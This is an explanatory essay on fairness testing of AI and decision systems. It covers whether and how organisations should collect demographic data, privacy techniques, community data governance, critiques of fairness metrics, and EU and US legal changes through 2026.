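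Recent studies report similar business pressures. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Several said that a model could perform well overall but poorly for particular groups. Fixing this could require collecting more data, which was hard to justify when the business wanted to launch on time. Fairness checks commonly relied on improvised scripts. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), based on accounts from 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, also found that fairness often came second to performance, deadlines and missing features.

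Generative AI adds a different difficulty, because a chatbot produces text on almost any subject and it may be unclear what a fair answer would be or which groups it affects. With a hiring model, a tester who has group labels can compare acceptance rates. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who test systems built on language models for outputs that demean social groups or leave them out. The interviewees' main complaint was that public tests often failed to measure what they were supposed to, or did not suit the product. Missing user data matters less here, because a tester can look for stereotypes in a text without knowing who asked for it. But some of these practitioners gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to fix, much like those who hesitated to look for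 bias in 2021.

User data also matters for studying whether a chatbot serves different people equally well, but OpenAI researchers found a way to do this without asking users for their race or gender. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the same opening request under different first names, such as Melissa and Anthony, and used a language model to compare the answers. They found no significant differences in quality. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers across all requests, although for an older model the rate was above 2% when users asked for a story. The language model's judgements of stereotypes matched human raters' closely for gender but less well for race.

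The method measures only how the chatbot reacts to a name. Real groups of users may also differ in what they ask and how they phrase it. If people who speak English as a second language get worse answers because of their wording, changing the name on the account will not reveal it.

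## When should demographic data be collected, and who should control it?

The practitioners in the 2021 interviews needed demographic data to look for bias, but many doubted that their companies should have it. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) ask under what conditions organisations should collect it. Sarah Villeneuve also worked at the Partnership on AI, and the two contributed equally to the paper.

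They accept that missing data hides discrimination. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. Until the data improved, it was hard to see how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities were. Leaving race out of a decision system does not make it fair either, because software can rely on things correlated with race, such as where someone lives.

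Collecting demographic data can harm the people it is supposed to protect, and Andrus and Villeneuve argue that better privacy technology removes only some of the harm. They want each use of the data to be clear, specific and limited, and they want the people described to have a say in it. Their argument grew out of Partnership on AI's white paper *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, which drew on published research, workshops and conversations with experts. Both documents describe possible harms and give examples, but neither estimates how often they occur.

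### Asking, labelling and guessing

An organisation can ask people which group they belong to, pay someone to label them from photos or text, or infer the answer statistically. Andrus and Villeneuve compare the three roughly as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | Completeness | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Probably the best | Often poor, because many people decline to answer | People know about the data and can refuse |
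| Labelling by others | Much lower, and a photo of a face cannot show some traits, such as sexuality | Good, but labelling a large dataset is expensive | People may never find out |
| Inference | The greatest risk of error when used alone | Good, and cheap at any scale | People may never find out |

Inferring demographic data is common because it is cheap and doesn't require asking anyone. In many fields, the law forbids asking people about sensitive attributes but does not forbid using inferred ones to check for discrimination. Inference also delays disputes about privacy, but they may be worse when they come, as Facebook found after the public learned that it had been inferring users' "ethnic affinity".

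The table ranks accuracy by how closely the data match what people would say about themselves. That is the wrong standard when discrimination depends on how others see them. Suppose hosts on a home-rental site accept 80% of guests they think are white and 60% of guests they think are Latino. If they think 100 of 200 self-identified Latino guests are white and the other 100 are Latino, they will accept 70% of the 200. If hosts also see everyone who identifies as white as white, a test based on self-identified race will find a gap of 10 percentage points, although the gap by perceived race is 20.

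Here, labellers who see the same names and photos as the hosts would provide better data. Andrus and Villeneuve cite an Airbnb study of guest acceptance rates as an example of this kind of labelling. A lender's model that isn't given photos of applicants needs a different test. So researchers need some idea of how the unfair treatment happens before they choose how to collect the data.

### What can go wrong

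For individuals, the most familiar risk is to privacy. Someone who obtains data on race, sexuality or immigration status can use it to discriminate against people or, in the worst cases, to help a government detain them. Removing names only partly protects people, since other details may still identify them. Those who withhold their data are not fully protected either, because a system can learn from people who shared theirs and infer the same traits in similar people.

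People can also end up in the wrong category, or find that no category fits them. This can be hurtful in itself, and it can make a fairness test miss how they are treated. Andrus and Villeneuve add that people may change their behaviour once they know how a system classifies them, but worry less about this when an organisation uses the data only to check for unequal outcomes.

The remaining risk to individuals is that an organisation will use their data for something they never agreed to. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN to help choose rehabilitation programmes for federal prisoners. The tool uses demographic data and criminal histories to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The case shows how quickly an institution under pressure can find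 a new use for data it already has, though it does not show that fairness testing leads to abuse, because nobody had collected PATTERN's data to test for fairness.

Communities face risks that individual consent cannot address. One is that companies and governments may use fairness as a reason to expand surveillance of groups they already watch closely. People may respond by hiding information. After users of Grindr, a dating app popular with gay men, learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it on the app.

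Demographic categories can also misdescribe a whole group. The surname-and-address method that lenders use follows the census in combining Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, so averages for the group can obscure the disadvantage of a community within it. Categories can also make a difference in treatment look like a difference between people. If a researcher measures criminality by arrests, heavily policed groups will appear more criminal.

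Finally, a company that holds the data can decide what counts as fair. Insurers did this when they promoted "actuarial fairness", the principle that people should pay for their own risk. They used statistics to justify charging some demographic groups more, which might otherwise have looked like plain discrimination. Software companies have a similar choice. In the earlier hiring example, an employer that alone holds the data could publish whichever looks better, the error rates or the ratio of pass rates. A company can also choose in good faith, since a legal team worried about liability will prefer the measure that courts use.

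### What privacy technology protects

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person from published results. In a simple version, people toss a coin before answering whether they belong to a group. Those who get heads tell the truth. Those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" doesn't prove that someone is a member, because about a quarter of non-members will also give that answer.

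The analyst can still estimate the total. If 30% of people belong to the group, about 0.5 × 30% + 25% = 40% will answer "yes". Subtracting the 25% and doubling the rest gives 30%. In the formal definition, changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the coin example, members answer "yes" 75% of the time and non-members 25%, so the factor is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

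This protection makes the results less accurate, especially for small groups. With 10,000 people, the coin tosses typically throw the estimate off by about 1 percentage point, but with 100 people the error is about 9 points. A test might therefore miss serious discrimination against small groups.

Secure multiparty computation lets organisations calculate something together without showing each other their data. Suppose a lender wants to count rejected applicants from one group. Software records each rejected applicant from that group as 1 and everyone else as 0, then splits each number into two random-looking parts. A 1 might become 58 and −57. One organisation receives all the first parts and another receives all the second parts. Each adds up its own list, and the two totals together give the true count. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that one part alone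 reveals nothing. The result itself is not hidden, so publishing one about a very small group could still expose someone.

Neither differential privacy nor encrypted computation gives people control over the categories or how their data is used. If a form offers only "male" and "female", differential privacy can hide a non-binary person's answer, but the answer will still be wrong. The same encrypted calculation can measure bias in loan approvals or help an advertiser decide whom to exclude.

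Apple used these ideas when it let people in some US states add identity cards to their iPhones and wanted to know whether the process worked less well for some groups. It analysed data on the phones themselves and added noise, according to Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data*. Apple also chose to ask users to opt in and to set a 90-day limit on keeping the data, neither of which the mathematics requires. Experts at two meetings held by the Partnership on AI supported testing products after release, but concluded that collecting data privately was not enough on its own to deal with the harms of collecting demographic data.

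### Giving people a say

Andrus and Villeneuve therefore turn to participatory data governance, which gives the people described by data a say in what is collected and how it is used. In a data cooperative, people pool their data and manage it together. In a data trust, an independent trustee looks after the data and decides who may use it. Members of either could, for example, choose their own gender categories, let a lender test its approval rates, and refuse to let it use the same data for advertising. They could still use encryption and added noise.

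There is some precedent for communities setting their own categories. Some Indigenous tribes that ran their own data collection rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by ancestry, in favour of their own understanding of who belonged. But a tribe already has members and institutions, which the customers of a bank or the users of a video app usually lack.

Even a well-run trust would leave some problems unsolved. Poorer people might join because they need the money, and so give up more privacy than others. Data from members could also expose people who never joined. US immigration authorities, for example, bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Members would also need some expertise in fairness testing to challenge a company's choice of measure.

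The largest obstacle is that companies have little reason to take part. Andrus and Villeneuve admit that trusts and cooperatives are unlikely to form unless someone outside the companies compels them to handle demographic data responsibly, or to work on discrimination at all. They take some hope from early experiments by Meta and Airbnb with outside organisations that hold data for fairness tests. These arrangements are weaker than what they propose, because an outside organisation can keep data safe without being accountable to the people the data describes.

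The Partnership on AI later drafted guidelines for companies that collect the data themselves. Data Values Digest's *How to build data justice into AI systems*, written by a member of the team while the draft was open for public comment, describes four principles. People should choose how to identify themselves, help define fairness, and give informed consent that continues over time, and the analysis should focus on the groups most at risk. The guidelines apply these principles to each stage from collection onwards, and separate baseline requirements from recommended practices. They are easier to adopt than a trust, but they depend on the company's goodwill. They also need an exception to the priority on self-identification for cases like the rental site, where perceived race is what matters.

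Community control of data may not be enough. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) studies three campaigns that relied on data to different degrees. In one, South Africa's Social Justice Coalition organised residents of Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town, to audit the city's sanitation services. City officials denied that the findings were valid and responded similarly to a second audit, so the organisers planned a third that would be too rigorous to attack. They had three days to collect and analyse the data, and residents' insights into the political causes of the failures were largely set aside because the available numbers could not support them. A later guide by a network of nonprofits warned of a "Data Trap", in which activists keep improving their evidence for officials who are determined to reject it.

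The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project in the San Francisco Bay Area began by mapping evictions, then added oral histories because the maps didn't show what eviction was like for the people involved. In Seattle, a group called Stop the Sweeps went further and used no statistics of its own. The city's public dashboard counted offers of shelter and pounds of "debris" removed when it cleared homeless encampments. Members went to the clearances and reported that some offers were unusable and that the "debris" included people's belongings, in one case a disabled person's mobility aid. Andrus and colleagues call this "generative epistemological refusal", which means rejecting the terms of the official data and offering a different account of the problem.

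The paper studies public services rather than fairness tests, and its three selected campaigns cannot show that refusal gets better results than counting. The Stop the Sweeps campaign had not ended the sweeps. Still, the South African case gives reason to doubt that better or more representative data will persuade an institution to act. It suggests that a community deciding whether to join a data trust should first ask what the company has committed to do with the results.

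### Is measurement the right place to start?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties nonprofit, is more optimistic about measurement. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) argues that companies should look for bias even when they lack demographic data, and that they should be careful about how they collect it. Some tests require no new data about real people. A company can send its résumé software fictional applications under names common in different communities. It can also search for clusters of users who get poor results without first naming a group, or compare how widely a platform distributes posts from different postcodes. Bogen acknowledges that the postcode test cannot show directly whether the platform treats Black users worse.

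Bogen also wants companies to work with affected communities, so the disagreement with Andrus and Villeneuve is mostly about what has to come first. Bogen's approach lets a company start now, using safeguards such as restricted access, separate teams and prompt deletion. That is an advantage if data trusts may never form, but it leaves the company to decide which questions to ask.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that these are the right questions. Narayanan argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its products predict job performance. One video-interview tool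 gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Even a useless tool that chose applicants at random would, on average, pass the four-fifths rule.

In other cases the missing protection is a chance to appeal. Automated systems have accused people of welfare fraud based on faulty data, and a scandal over one such system led the entire Dutch cabinet to resign. Equal error rates would not have helped someone wrongly accused who could not challenge the decision. The Partnership on AI's white paper makes a similar point about risk scores used to decide whether to jail people before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are biased, although punishing people for what they might do is arguably the greater harm.

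This is a strong argument against collecting sensitive data to improve a system that does not work or should not exist. It is a weaker argument against testing a useful product, such as a voice assistant that fails one group three times as often as everyone else. Narayanan does not reject such tests, but treats fairness measures as ways to diagnose problems, not as targets. A company would do well to check that its system works and that people can contest its decisions before asking anyone for their race.

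### The law in December 2026

EU law has become more permissive. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, use special category data to detect and correct bias. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force in July 2026 and extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers reasoned that bias can also arise in these other systems, for example in tools that score applications for public permits.

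The new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must limit re-use of the data, secure it, control access, keep it from other parties, and record why the processing was needed. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

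This removes much of the legal doubt that made companies avoid collecting data on race. It changes nothing for gender and age, which were never special category data, and it does not make people more willing to answer a survey. It also does little to give people control over their data, since the permission rests on a substantial public interest and does not require each person's consent. The ban on access by other parties protects privacy, but it also appears to stop a company that relies on this permission from passing the data to a data trust or an outside auditor.

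The extension allows companies to test for bias but doesn't require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to, but the amendment delayed their duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

US federal policy has moved away from testing. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to remove the doctrine from their rules and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections Regulation B* explains. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective 21 July 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act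 does not cover disparate impact. The bureau had already stopped using the doctrine in its supervision and looked instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

In principle, this eases one of the fears from the 2021 interviews, since a lender that measures an unintended disparity is less likely to create evidence against itself under that law. But it also removes a major reason for lenders to measure disparities at all. Lenders that consider race when building a fairer model may feel no safer, because the bureau is still looking for intentional discrimination. Two civil rights and community groups, a software developer, and a company that does statistical analysis for banks sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit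 against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

The bureau also cut back a 2023 rule that would have made lenders collect demographic data on small-business borrowers. The rule will now cover about 280 lenders instead of about 2,500, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule*, and collection will not begin until January 2028. The new version drops the detailed race and ethnicity categories, so the data will not separate Vietnamese from Indian business owners, for example. It keeps a useful safeguard, described in Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB scales back the small business credit data collection rule*, that generally bars staff who decide on loans from seeing the applicant's demographic data. Most small-business lenders will have only guesses based on surnames and addresses, and will face less outside pressure to make them.
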